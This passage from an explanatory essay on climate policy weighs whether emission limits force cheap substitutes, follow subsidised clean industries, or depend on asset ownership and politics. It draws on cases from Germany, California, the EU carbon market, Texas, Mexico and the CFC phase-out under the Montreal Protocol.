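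Some of the evidence concerns limits directly. In seven European countries, building codes that required 10 percent better insulation led to 3 percent more patents on energy efficiency. When the European Union announced stricter carbon dioxide limits for cars, each 1 percent cut in permitted emissions produced about 0.6 percent more green patents, which is what the firm's bet implies. The reviewers warn of publication bias here, because researchers prefer to study rules that seem to have worked.

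There is much less evidence that policy makes products cheaper. The review found 27 quantitative studies of how energy and carbon prices affect patents but only three of how they affect cost or performance. Very few of the nearly 100 experience-curve studies tested whether deployment caused the fall in costs. The review's case for causation is based mainly on case studies and on breakdowns of where the savings came from. Much of the evidence on solar and wind also concerns feed-in tariffs and other public support, so it shows that a guaranteed market lowers costs but not that a limit would.

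*Environmental Policies and Innovation in Renewable Energy*, a 2023 International Monetary Fund working paper by Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, covered 40 countries from 2000 to 2021. It found that stricter climate policy led to more green patents, and that the effect grew over several years. The effect was statistically significant only for technology support and for a group of policies that includes both emission limits and research subsidies. That is some evidence against relying on carbon prices alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of the limits from that of the subsidies. It is also uncertain whether policy leads to green invention or countries with more green invention adopt more green policy. Bettarelli and colleagues used countries' exposure to climate risk to isolate the effect of policy, and still found that it increased patents. An earlier study in the review by Grubb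 and colleagues also accounted for the possible reverse effect, and found that the mix of policies had no significant effect on renewable-energy patents.

### When forcing works

Forcing depends on a credible threat, and the strictest limits are often the least credible, because enforcing them would close factories. If every firm expects the government to give in and none invests, the government will have to give in. The firms can't rely on this if one of them invests anyway, as Honda, GM and Volvo each did. Ruckelshaus also made his threat more believable by starting in California, where a failure would have disrupted one market rather than the whole country. The threat was weaker in the EU's emissions trading system. Regulated firms filed about 9 percent more climate-related patents in its first years, but an oversupply of allowances repeatedly made the price collapse, and one study found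 that this discouraged patenting.

The technology also has to be nearly ready. In 1970 the converter had about fifteen years of research behind it, and the government could remove its main obstacle, leaded petrol. The electric car of 1990 needed a different battery, which regulators could not create by requiring it.

Having few producers helps because each has enough sales to recover its research costs and a regulator can check them all. But a few firms can more easily resist a limit together, as the conspiracy case suggests. The best arrangement is probably a few large producers facing outside suppliers or foreign rivals who would profit from the limit. The other standard example of limits leading to substitutes is the replacement of CFCs after the Montreal Protocol, the subject of Edward Parson's history and Eugenie Dugoua's patent study.

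### Telling this view from its rival

If limits bring about substitutes, research should increase when firms begin to believe a limit is coming, and the substitute should reach the market between the first serious threat of a limit and its enforcement. If limits instead follow cheap substitutes, the substitute should be affordable before anyone seriously threatens a limit. The date a limit took effect can't show which view is right, because on both views the substitute is usually on sale by then.

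If this view is right, patents should rise most among the firms that a limit covers and their suppliers, and fall back if the government weakens or drops the limit. Industry forecasts of the cost of complying should usually turn out too high, partly because firms exaggerate when they lobby and partly because forecasts can't include inventions that nobody has made yet. In steel, cement and aviation, a firm date for a strict limit should lead to cheaper clean processes, even where none is close to competitive today, if companies believe the date will hold.

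## The view that public support comes first and limits follow

When a government first proposes to limit emissions, the companies that would lose already exist, but most of those that would gain do not. Advocates of policy sequencing therefore advise governments to start with subsidies, which cost coal companies nothing at first and create wind and solar firms with business to protect. As these firms grow, they make clean power cheaper and lobby for rules that would bring them more business, until a stricter limit can pass.

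The political scientist Nina Kelsey, in *The Green Spiral* (2014), asked why some international environmental negotiations succeed while others stall after modest early progress. She looked for the answer in a loop she named the green spiral, in which policy changes industry and industry then changes policy. In Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, the law professor Eric Biber applies the idea to national climate policy. He advises governments to concentrate subsidies on a few industries, because money spread thinly will not prompt the large investments that change what a company wants from politics.

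Trancik's cycle of pledges and falling costs works through prices, but the green spiral also works through lobbying, so it could in principle continue even if clean power stayed expensive.

Suppose a limit would cost five coal companies $200 million each and give 50 million people cleaner air worth $40 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, but few people campaign over $40. If earlier subsidies have created 100 solar firms that would each gain $3 million from the limit, those firms have a reason to lobby for it. Their combined gain of $300 million is still much less than the coal companies' $1 billion loss, so the new industry may need years of support before it can win.

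### Four barriers

Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, observed that most policies to support clean industries came before any direct carbon price. They argued that California and the European Union followed this order, which built up interest groups that favoured cutting emissions and made the cuts cheaper. Many economists would have preferred a carbon price from the start, along with public money for basic research.

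In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues explained how an early policy might make a later one possible. They identified four barriers to strict climate policy and the measures that could ease each one.

| Barrier | Why it blocks a strict limit | Earlier measure that eases it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Clean technology is expensive, or the policy buys few cuts for the money | Subsidise the technology until it is cheap, then replace the subsidy with a carbon price |
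| Distribution of gains and losses | The losers are few and well organised, and the winners are scattered | Build up clean industries, and compensate the losers with exemptions or free allowances |
| Institutions | Officials lack expertise, or a hostile ministry can block the measure | Expand an agency that already does similar work, and start with measures that fewer bodies can veto |
| Free-riding | Other countries benefit without paying, and factories may move there | Join with willing countries, pay reluctant ones to take part, and spread clean technology through trade |

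The tightest barrier sets the limit on a policy. Suppose voters will accept a carbon price of up to $20 a tonne, industry will block anything above $35, and the regulator can enforce up to $50. The highest feasible price is $20. If cheaper solar power raises the voters' limit to $60, the feasible price rises only to $35, and further cost cuts won't raise it until the government deals with industry. This may explain why a large fall in costs sometimes has little effect on the rules.

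Pahle and colleagues also say that anyone claiming sequencing must show that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy lowered it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to prove, and they present their two cases, Germany and California, as illustrations.

### How the opponents change as costs fall

Breetz, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *The political logics of clean energy transitions*, divide the experience curve into three stages, each with different politics. This pattern is less encouraging than the simple version of the spiral, in which support grows steadily as the technology gets cheaper.

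At the top of the curve, when the technology is expensive and rare, established companies dominate energy policy but have little reason to fight a subsidy that takes no business from them. California's 1990 electric-car mandate had no industry coalition behind it, and carmakers gave it little attention because they were busy lobbying over the rest of the programme. Even when a subsidy is politically easy, it may not produce a working technology. Between 2007 and 2012 Norway spent more than $850 million on capturing carbon dioxide from gas-fired power plants. The spending allowed a divided coalition to approve a new gas plant, but the government abandoned the full-scale capture project in 2013.

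In the middle of the curve, the technology starts to take customers from established companies, and they fight back. In 2008 Arizona's main electricity company largely accepted a rule that credited customers for the solar power they sent to the grid. It had about 900 solar customers in January 2009 and nearly 16,000 by 2013. In 2012 it began helping anti-solar candidates for the state's utility commission, and after they won, the commission ended $40 million a year in solar incentives and added monthly charges for solar customers. In Ohio, the lower house passed a renewable-energy quota unanimously in 2008, but within a few years the state froze it under pressure from electricity companies with unprofitable coal plants, even though wind power was by then competitive there. These cases count against the idea that a narrower cost gap always makes a policy easier to keep.

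Once costs have fallen, people buy some products, such as efficient light bulbs, without any help. Wind and solar farms still need new power lines, storage and market rules. Storage was itself new and expensive when California began requiring it in 2010, so the state's success with solar power left it with another technology whose cost had to come down.

### Germany

Germany passed its first feed-in law in 1990. Officials at the environment ministry later used their experience with it to design a stronger law.

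A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998. The Greens wanted to tax pollution, but the Social Democrats had close ties to industry and the coal unions. In 1999 the government began raising taxes on fuel and electricity but exempted coal and cut the rate for energy-intensive industry by up to 80 percent. Both parties could agree to support renewable energy because it promised jobs and imposed no direct cost on polluters. The Renewable Energy Act of 2000 set a target of 12 percent renewable electricity by 2010 and guaranteed the prices described earlier. In 2002 the environment minister took over responsibility for renewables from the economics ministry, which had mostly defended the established energy companies.

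Solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000. By 2017, electricity from large solar farms cost around €70 per megawatt-hour (Pahle and colleagues give €7, evidently a mistake for 7 cents per kilowatt-hour). Meanwhile, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20 to 30 percent, then set a target of at least 80 percent by 2050.

The cost of all this nearly ended the sequence. Between 2012 and 2013 the surcharge that paid for renewables rose from €35.90 to €52.70 per megawatt-hour, which would have raised the yearly charge for a household using 3.5 megawatt-hours from about €126 to €184. The government responded by reforming the tariff in 2014 and later setting support through auctions. It also protected industry, and by 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which together used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, were fully or partly exempt from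 the surcharge.

This is good evidence that support can sustain itself politically, even though much of Germany's solar manufacturing collapsed in the 2010s. It is weaker evidence that support leads to limits, because a renewable-energy target guarantees a market for clean power without capping emissions. The main limit on German coal plants in these years was the EU emissions cap, which began in 2005, when solar power was still very expensive. Germany added its own carbon price for heating and road fuels in 2021, starting at €25 a tonne. That fits the predicted order of support before limits, but wind and solar farms did not directly compete with those fuels.

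### California

California began with limits on air pollution, which were in place in the 1960s, and added policies for energy conservation and renewable power in the 1970s and 1980s. Electricity companies got used to environmental rules while a renewable-energy industry grew. In 2002 the state required electricity companies to buy a rising share of renewable power and passed a law to cut greenhouse gases from new cars.

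The climate law of 2006 set a binding limit on the state's total emissions. Another law stopped electricity companies from signing long-term contracts for coal power, including power from other states. The air regulator had decades of experience and the technical staff to carry out the climate law, and it later created a cap-and-trade market covering most of the economy. In 2010 opponents put a measure on the ballot that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules. Clean-energy companies and some electricity companies helped defeat it. In 2015 the state raised its renewable target to 50 percent by 2030, and in 2016 it extended its emission limits to 2030.

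Cheap solar power can't explain the 2006 law, because the typical installed price of a large American solar farm did not fall by almost 60 percent until after 2007–09. An existing clean industry and an experienced regulator are more plausible explanations. The 2010 vote is probably the best single example of the green spiral.

But California had other advantages. Breetz and her co-authors note that its electricity companies had lost influence after the state's power crisis, and that since 1981 the state had paid public-interest advocates for their work before the utility regulator. Pahle and colleagues think the carbon market owed more to an official advisory team's recommendation than to pressure over costs. And because California started with smog rules, its history doesn't show that support has to come first. Pahle and colleagues themselves call the starting point of a sequence an arbitrary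 choice.

### The EU carbon market

The EU's emissions trading system is a better test of whether a weak limit can become a strong one. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) reconstructs the system's history from documents and interviews with 19 experts, 11 of them German.

At first each government set its own cap and gave companies nearly all their allowances free. A 2009 reform created a single cap that would fall each year from 2013, and it made power stations buy most of their allowances. The economic crisis and imported carbon credits then left about 2 billion surplus allowances, and prices stayed low. The EU decided in 2015 to create a reserve that would withdraw surplus allowances from 2019. In 2018 it doubled the rate of withdrawal until 2023 and arranged for the reserve to cancel allowances above a certain number. It also increased the yearly cut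 in the cap from 1.74 to 2.2 percent of a fixed baseline, which moved the date when the cap would reach zero from the late 2060s to the late 2050s. A 2023 reform nearly doubled the yearly cut. More than 3 billion allowances have been cancelled since then, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*.

Leipprand and colleagues found that the scheme's weak start helped it. Low prices disproved industry's warnings about ruinous costs and gave reformers proof that the system was too lax. Industry lobbyists spent their effort asking for more free allowances, when they might otherwise have fought the whole scheme. National governments were tired of bargaining with their own companies and were glad to let the EU set the cap.

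The predicted alliance between renewable-energy companies and supporters of carbon pricing did not form for many years. Seven interviewees described the two groups as rivals. Renewable-energy companies feared that a carbon market would replace their subsidies, while their critics argued that subsidies under a fixed cap only moved emissions elsewhere. The groups have since moved closer, partly because the reserve weakened that argument. Renewable energy still helped the carbon market by lowering costs and giving power companies a new business, and much of the power sector now supports a high carbon price.

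The EU's emissions limit tightened more steadily than the support for renewables that, on this view, should have prepared the way for it. Generous national subsidies became very expensive as solar installations boomed, first in Spain around 2007 and then in countries including Italy and the Czech Republic. Governments cut support abruptly, sometimes for plants already built, and many jobs disappeared. The EU made national renewable targets binding in 2009 but dropped that requirement for 2030, although it raised the overall target. The limit's steadier record is now less secure, since the European Commission proposed in July 2026 to let some companies keep free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034, as CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* reports.

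### Objections

The Hartwell Paper warns that subsidies become harder to defend as they succeed, which fits what happened in Germany and Spain. The cost also often falls on people who gain little from the subsidy. Biber notes that early electric-car subsidies mostly go to richer buyers, while all taxpayers pay for them.

Governments also struggle to set the right subsidy rate when costs are falling fast. Ontario meant to give solar developers an 11 percent return, but an official audit found that some were earning 23 percent. The mistake probably cost almost 1 billion Canadian dollars and helped end the programme. Economists call such excess profits rents, and Meckling and colleagues list them among the main dangers of starting with subsidies.

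Clean-energy firms may also want support without wanting limits. Suppose coal plants set the market price of electricity and emit 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Raising the carbon price by €10 a tonne then raises the price of electricity by about €9 per megawatt-hour. A solar farm that sells at the market price earns that much more, while one with a guaranteed price earns nothing extra. If the government plans to replace the guarantee with a carbon price, the second farm has good reason to object. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable-energy coalition, entrenched by subsidies, opposed stricter carbon pricing as a replacement for them.

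The sequence depends on governments eventually moving from subsidies to limits. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues used a model of the American economy to compare starting with subsidies and starting with penalties. In the model, a strategy that began with subsidies still needed penalties of similar size later, though the subsidies may make those penalties easier to pass.

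Policy support also does not necessarily become smaller or simpler as a technology matures, Jewell, Cherp and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action*. They divide the growth of subsidised technologies into four phases: growth is erratic at first, accelerates as profits and political support build, levels off as obstacles appear, and finally slows. Their conclusion complicates the plan to phase out subsidies and bring in a carbon price, and it fits the second and third stages that Breetz and her co-authors describe. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, still recommends clean-industry support before carbon taxes for the United States, where so much growth depends on consumer spending.

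### What to expect if the view is right

If support leads to limits, countries should adopt strict limits after they have supported clean industries. Economist Manuel Linsenmeier and co-authors have looked for this order across countries. The size of a country's clean industries should also predict the strictness of its limits better than the price of the technology. Clean-energy firms should lobby for limits even while their product is still expensive, since on this view their interests matter as well as their costs.

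Countries that only import cheap panels will probably lag in restricting coal, though perhaps not by much, because imported panels still have local installers and owners, who can lobby too. Germany's solar coalition outlasted most of its panel factories.

If this view is right, limits should survive political attacks where many firms have invested expecting them to last, as in California in 2010, and fail where a subsidy crisis has already bankrupted those firms. The reversals since 2023 are a harder test, because many came after clean industries had grown large. In steel and cement, public money for clean plants should eventually produce companies that ask for limits on their dirtier competitors. If those companies ask only for more money, the sequence has stopped at public support.

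## The view that low cost does not decide the politics

By 2020 every government could buy the same cheap solar panels, yet some restricted coal and gas while others protected them. Sceptics of the cost argument accept that clean technology has become much cheaper, but they conclude that price matters less than who owns the polluting assets, who profits from the clean ones and who is in power. They draw on political science, economic geography and country studies, and their arguments are not always consistent with one another.

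### Owners with more to lose

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets that climate change damages, such as coastal property and fisheries. Assets here include any source of income, even a miner's skills. Climate policy lowers the value of oil fields and coal plants, so their owners try to block it. The politics become "existential" when an owner could lose something of central importance altogether. A company can bargain over a 10 percent fall in profits, but it has little reason to compromise if the whole business would disappear. The paper cites an estimate that meeting the Paris Agreement's 2°C target could wipe out $4 trillion of fossil-fuel investments.

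They attribute these losses mainly to climate change and climate policy. They mention cheap technology only briefly, suggesting that countries rich in fossil fuels may raise their subsidies "as clean alternatives proliferate". But their argument can be extended to cheap technology. Suppose a coal plant will earn $500 million over its remaining life. While the substitute is expensive, the owner puts the chance of a closure law at 5 percent, so the expected loss is $25 million. If a cheaper substitute raises that chance to 50 percent, the expected loss rises to $250 million, and the owner has ten times as much reason to lobby.

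This holds only up to a point. If solar power gets cheaper and competition cuts the plant's remaining profit to $100 million, even a closure law that is certain to pass costs the owner only $100 million. A subsidy for coal, or a rule that holds solar back, could be worth up to $400 million to the owner. Cheaper clean technology should therefore increase resistance to limits at first and later turn it into demands for protection. This fits the case of the Arizona electricity company that campaigned against solar incentives once its customers began installing panels.

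Falling asset values also weaken the owners. Colgan and colleagues assume that an owner's political power depends on what its assets are worth, so a shrinking coal industry has more reason to fight climate policy but less money to fight it with. Some owners also change sides, as carmakers that hope to profit from electric vehicles have done by supporting policies they used to resist. The power companies Exelon and Pacific Gas and Electric left the US Chamber of Commerce over its conduct on climate change. Norway is rich in oil but fairly favourable to climate policy, partly because it has moved its oil wealth into an investment fund. Asset ownership therefore explains why climate policy is delayed better than it explains why the policy would fail permanently.

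### Profit instead of cost

The geographer Brett Christophers argues in his 2024 book *The Price Is Wrong* that investors care about expected profit, which cheap electricity does not guarantee. Turner and Van Horn (2024) interviewed him about this in *Why Private Investment Isn't Driving a Rapid Green Transition*. A solar farm needs a large loan to build and costs almost nothing to run, so in practice lenders decide whether it goes ahead, and they want to know what it will earn over the next 20 or 25 years.

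That is hard to predict because of how electricity markets work. In most of them, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price that every plant receives. Each new solar farm therefore lowers the midday price for the others nearby. Suppose a farm's lifetime cost is $40 per megawatt-hour and it sells at an average of $50, for a profit of $10. Ten years later a new farm costs $30 per megawatt-hour, but so many others have opened that the average midday price is $28. The new farm loses $2 on every megawatt-hour, even though its cost is a quarter lower.

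Christophers's most telling example is the American debate of 2021 and 2022, when tax credits for wind and solar were about to expire. Most estimates already showed renewable power costing less than fossil power. Yet Christophers recalls in *The renewable energy paradox* that independent commentators as well as the industry warned that investment would collapse without the credits. He also told Turner and Van Horn that investment has collapsed every time a government has made large cuts to its support. Long-term contracts with companies such as Amazon can replace a subsidy, but he thinks there are too few buyers of that size.

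His claim that returns are low has weaker support. According to Boston University's *Webinar Summary*, he puts them at 5 to 7 percent, far below the returns on fossil fuels. Willems (2024), in a review of the book, objects that the book gives little data for this claim and that the International Energy Agency reported the opposite in 2021, with renewable power earning several times more than fossil fuels. Willems also points out that a bank mainly needs a borrower's income to be steady, because it only wants the loan repaid. If so, the real problem is price volatility, which governments can reduce with more power lines, storage and better market rules.

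Solar capacity has kept growing fast since then, which also counts against Christophers's argument, because it means many developers expected to profit. However, most of the growth was in China, where state-owned companies do much of the building, and public ownership is one of the remedies he proposes.

Christophers says little about emission limits, but his argument about investment matters for them. If a government closes coal plants because clean power is cheap, companies may not build the clean power unless the government keeps paying them. On the other hand, a limit would make clean power more profitable. In Bloomberg's *Profits Not Prices Drive Renewable Development, New Book Says*, Christophers agreed that his argument was partly a case for a carbon tax. He added that the returns on fossil fuels do not affect most developers, because they are only deciding whether to build a wind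 farm. This understates the tax's effect, because it would also raise the market price that a wind farm earns.

### What an average hides

A global average cost is a poor guide to the interest rate a particular developer pays. Suppose a solar plant costs $700 per kilowatt and each kilowatt generates 1.75 megawatt-hours a year for 25 years. At 5 percent interest, the plant must earn about $28 per megawatt-hour to repay its cost. At 12 percent, it must earn about $51. A gas plant is less sensitive to interest because much of its cost is fuel, which is bought over the plant's life. Christophers told Turner and Van Horn that private finance for wind and solar can be five or six times as expensive in some African countries as in most of Europe.

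This objection is about measuring cost properly, so it corrects the cheap-substitute view without refuting it. A separate issue is who bears the local effects of clean power. Wind and solar farms need a lot of land, and Christophers notes that developers look for it where it is cheap, often far from the cities that use the electricity. People living beside the turbines gain little from a lower average cost unless the developer shares the savings with them, for example through rents or local taxes.

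Some places also value the polluting industry for more than the income it brings. Colgan and colleagues describe Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people whose coal mine and power plants directly employ 8,000. The town venerates the patron saint of miners, and its logo is an "on" button. Colgan and colleagues expect people there to defend coal with patriotic and populist arguments as well as arguments about jobs.

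Party politics is another complication, because in many countries people with left-leaning views are more likely to support environmental policy. But the effects of identity, party and ownership are hard to separate. The three American states with the highest emissions per person, Wyoming, North Dakota and West Virginia, all lean right and have large fossil-fuel industries. Better evidence would come from a place where the government changed while costs and assets stayed much the same.

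### Spread without limits

Texas had little interest in promoting clean energy, yet solar capacity on its grid grew from 1.3 to 18.8 gigawatts in about five years, according to Legal Planet's *The Best Reason for Optimism About Climate Action* (2024). Developers added 5 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2024 alone. The state legislature responded by trying to subsidize new gas plants, not by restricting gas.

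A cheap technology may therefore make limits less likely. If solar farms get built without a law, people who want them have less reason to campaign for one. This is the single-state version of the bottom row of Barrett's treaty table, where every country cuts emissions voluntarily.

Policy also contributed to the growth in Texas. Solar developers there could claim federal tax credits, and the state had earlier made electricity customers pay for long power lines to its windy west. This partly reconciles the Texas case with Christophers's argument, which would otherwise make it hard to explain why developers built so much.

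New solar power also does not necessarily close gas plants. Suppose a grid gets 100 units of electricity from gas, and demand grows by 20 units. If solar supplies all 20, it provides a sixth of the electricity, but emissions have not fallen. A limit on emissions would still be useful, even though fewer people were asking for one.

Texas is good evidence that cheap solar power does not lead to emission limits by itself, but poor evidence that it prevents them, because Texas would probably not have limited gas even if solar had stayed expensive. The gas subsidies followed the deadly winter blackout of 2021, after which legislators wanted plants that could run on demand, so the subsidies were not simply a response to competition from solar.

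### Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico

The most direct study of whether governments respond to falling costs is by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI and the NewClimate Institute. For each country, the researchers first calculated how much more renewable power existing plans could deliver if they used up-to-date cost forecasts. They then interviewed people involved in energy planning and climate policy to find out whether anyone had taken the lower costs into account (Eckstein, Kurdziel and colleagues, 2020, *Decreasing costs of renewables*). The team held a workshop in Jakarta in March 2020 and did the Mexican and Argentine interviews online because of the pandemic (Fraunhofer ISI, *Implications of the decrease of RES-E and battery cost projections*).

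| Country | What the lower costs would allow by 2030 | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 38–43% renewable electricity instead of the planned 26% | Economic crises, weak power lines, large gas reserves |
| Indonesia | 85 gigawatts of renewable capacity for the price of 70 | Double-digit interest rates, a state electricity company that can refuse outside power, a strong coal industry |
| Mexico | 52 gigawatts of renewable capacity for the price of 37 | A government committed to the state oil company, Pemex |

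None of the three governments had used these savings to set higher targets. The researchers found no evidence that cost played a part in any of Indonesia's planning documents. Argentine officials and experts thought the lower costs were relevant, but other problems outweighed them. Yet in a 2019 survey that Eckstein and colleagues cite, the cost of cutting emissions was one of the main barriers to stronger climate pledges. Some governments may therefore be citing a cost they have not recently checked.

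Mexico is the strongest case for the sceptics. A 2013 reform opened its electricity market to private companies, and the auctions that followed produced some of the lowest solar prices in the world. Wind and solar rose from 1.5 to 7 percent of generation by 2019. The grid was not a central obstacle, and the low bids suggest that finance was cheap. President López Obrador's government, which took office in 2018, left the reform laws in place but made new renewable projects almost impossible in practice, even though clean power had not become more expensive.

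All three countries in the study are major fossil-fuel producers, so it cannot show how cheap solar power affects countries that import their coal and gas. It examined targets for renewable power, not emission limits, and only at one point in 2020. The researchers themselves expect the argument to shift towards renewables as costs keep falling, according to Fraunhofer ISI's press release, *Falling costs for renewables do not automatically lead to increased climate protection*. Eckstein and colleagues also note that Vietnam and India had added a lot of renewable power despite their dependence on fossil fuels.

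### How the other views reply

People who think emission limits depend on cheap substitutes can say that clean power was not yet cheap in Indonesia or Argentina once interest and power lines are counted. That is a fair reply for those two countries, but not for Mexico. They can also point to the United States, where a major climate bill failed in the Senate in 2010 and another passed in 2022, after solar power had become cheap. Legal Planet uses this comparison to argue that cheap clean energy allows much stronger policy. But the 2010 bill would have capped emissions, while the 2022 law mostly offered subsidies, so the comparison doesn't show that lower costs made a limit possible.

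Advocates of technology forcing can accept most of what Christophers says. If clean power earns too little, limiting its competitor is an obvious way to raise its income. They can also answer the asset argument, because owners rarely stay united. Colgan and colleagues themselves note that a company may support a costly rule if it would cost its rivals more, as GM did when it told Congress that its catalytic converters were ready.

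People who think public support comes first have the best reply to the three-country study. Eckstein and colleagues observe that none of the countries had a local industry making renewable equipment, which made it hard for clean power to gain lasting political support. On the support-first view, that industry is the missing step. Jessica Green, a co-author of the asset theory, has moved in the same direction. According to *Existential Politics*, the University of Toronto's summary of her 2025 book, she wants to use international tax, finance and trade institutions to create new owners of green assets and constrain the owners of fossil assets. Her proposal is close to a global version of the green spiral, with more emphasis on weakening opponents.

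### What the sceptics should expect to see

If the sceptics are right, the size of a country's fossil-fuel industry and the party in power should predict its emission limits better than the local price of clean electricity. Lobbying against limits should increase as clean power becomes competitive, and governments may have to pay the industry's owners to accept closures, as some did with coal. Cutting public support should reduce investment in wind and solar even where they are the cheapest source of new power.

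On this view, governments will weaken limits even where the clean option is already cheaper. This prediction best separates it from the other three views, which give reasons for such a limit to survive, because it costs voters little and the companies that invested in the substitute will want to keep the limit.

The rollbacks of 2023 to 2026 are the obvious evidence for this view, but a repeal alone proves little, because a government might drop a limit that cheap clean power has made unnecessary, as the Texas argument implies. The evidence is stronger if the same government also blocks permits for wind farms or pays old coal plants to stay open, since it is then giving up cheap power or spending money to protect the polluting product. Protecting an existing coal plant supports the view only if clean power, with finance and storage included, would be cheaper than running the plant.

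## Ozone: did CFC substitutes exist before the Montreal Protocol?

Some people cite the replacement of CFCs to show that emission limits come only after cheap substitutes exist, and others to show that limits lead to those substitutes. Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, held that the treaty pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as an existing substitute.

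### Why some uses were easier to replace

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are unusually stable, nonflammable, nontoxic and cheap to make. From 1928, refrigerator makers used them in place of coolants that were poisonous or flammable. By the 1970s, companies also used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean microchips.

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans. A pump or a roll-on stick does the same job as a spray can, and hydrocarbon gases such as butane can push out hairspray for less money. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was much harder, because engineers design the whole machine around one coolant. A replacement had to behave like a CFC but contain less chlorine, the element that destroys ozone.

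*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) explains that chemists knew where to look for CFC substitutes. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in the refrigerant CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do almost none. The first patents on such compounds date from the 1930s.

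HCFC-22 could replace CFCs in some foams, and American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging in 1988. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which the chemical companies expected to be the hardest CFC to replace. American military specifications also required CFC solvents.

### From the first warning to the end of DuPont's research

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile argued against early restrictions.

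Makers of spray cans began dropping CFCs before the government required it. SC Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and then advertised against products that still contained them. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Here a cheap substitute did come before the limit. But price can't be the whole explanation, because the alternatives were available before 1974 and most companies didn't adopt them until customers became alarmed.

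The loss of the spray market left American producers with too many CFC factories. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) found that the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade, so DuPont earned little from CFCs.

DuPont had also started work on the harder uses. Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend regulation beyond sprays, but industry resisted and the threat of new rules soon faded. New scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent, and the incoming Reagan administration disliked regulation.

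By about 1981 DuPont and the other producers had stopped their research on substitutes. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs remained legal. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". The research began when a limit looked possible and ended when it no longer did, which fits the view that limits come first.

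### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted such a loss, and scientists disagreed about the cause. DuPont reviewed the evidence in June 1986. Its models showed that growing CFC production would seriously deplete ozone in almost every scenario, and its managers accepted that production should not rise. That September the company publicly supported an international limit.

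Maxwell and Briscoe think commercial interest lay behind this as well as science. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs believed that strict American regulation was inevitable without an international limit, which would also bind European competitors. The substitutes would be specialised chemicals with fewer producers and a projected price five to ten times that of CFCs, so they would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont resembles the firm in the earlier example that sells both the old product and its replacement, except that DuPont was earning so little from CFCs that a limit could leave it better off.

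DuPont's support was limited, though. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end CFC production within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. In Montreal, 24 countries and the European Commission agreed to halve CFC production and use by about 1998 and to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. DuPont accepted the agreement as better than a stricter American law.

### Three meanings of "existed"

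Saying that a CFC substitute existed could mean that chemists knew the molecule, that factories could produce it in quantity, or that buyers could afford it. In 1987, a substitute could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and which ones it met depended on the use.

| Use | Known to chemists in 1987 | Ready to produce at scale | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Yes | Yes, already on sale | Yes, often cheaper than CFCs |
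| Foams | Yes | HCFC-22 only, for some foams | Probably, where HCFC-22 worked |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Yes, including HFC-134a | HFC-134a not until about 1990 | At several times the price of CFCs |
| Cleaning electronics | No agreed replacement | No | Unknown |

HCFC-22 is probably the best evidence that substitutes already existed, because companies were making it in large quantities before the treaty. Sources disagree about how far it could have replaced CFCs. Dugoua writes that its toxicity severely limited its use outside foams, while Falkner reports that producers first offered it to refrigerator makers as the best replacement for CFC-12.

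The cost estimates are stronger evidence against the idea that emission limits wait for cheap substitutes. At the end of the 1970s, producers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. In 1987, an expert team assembled by the EPA estimated three to five times as much, and the projections that Maxwell and Briscoe report are higher still. Different people made these estimates for different purposes, but they don't show the cost gap narrowing before governments agreed to the treaty.

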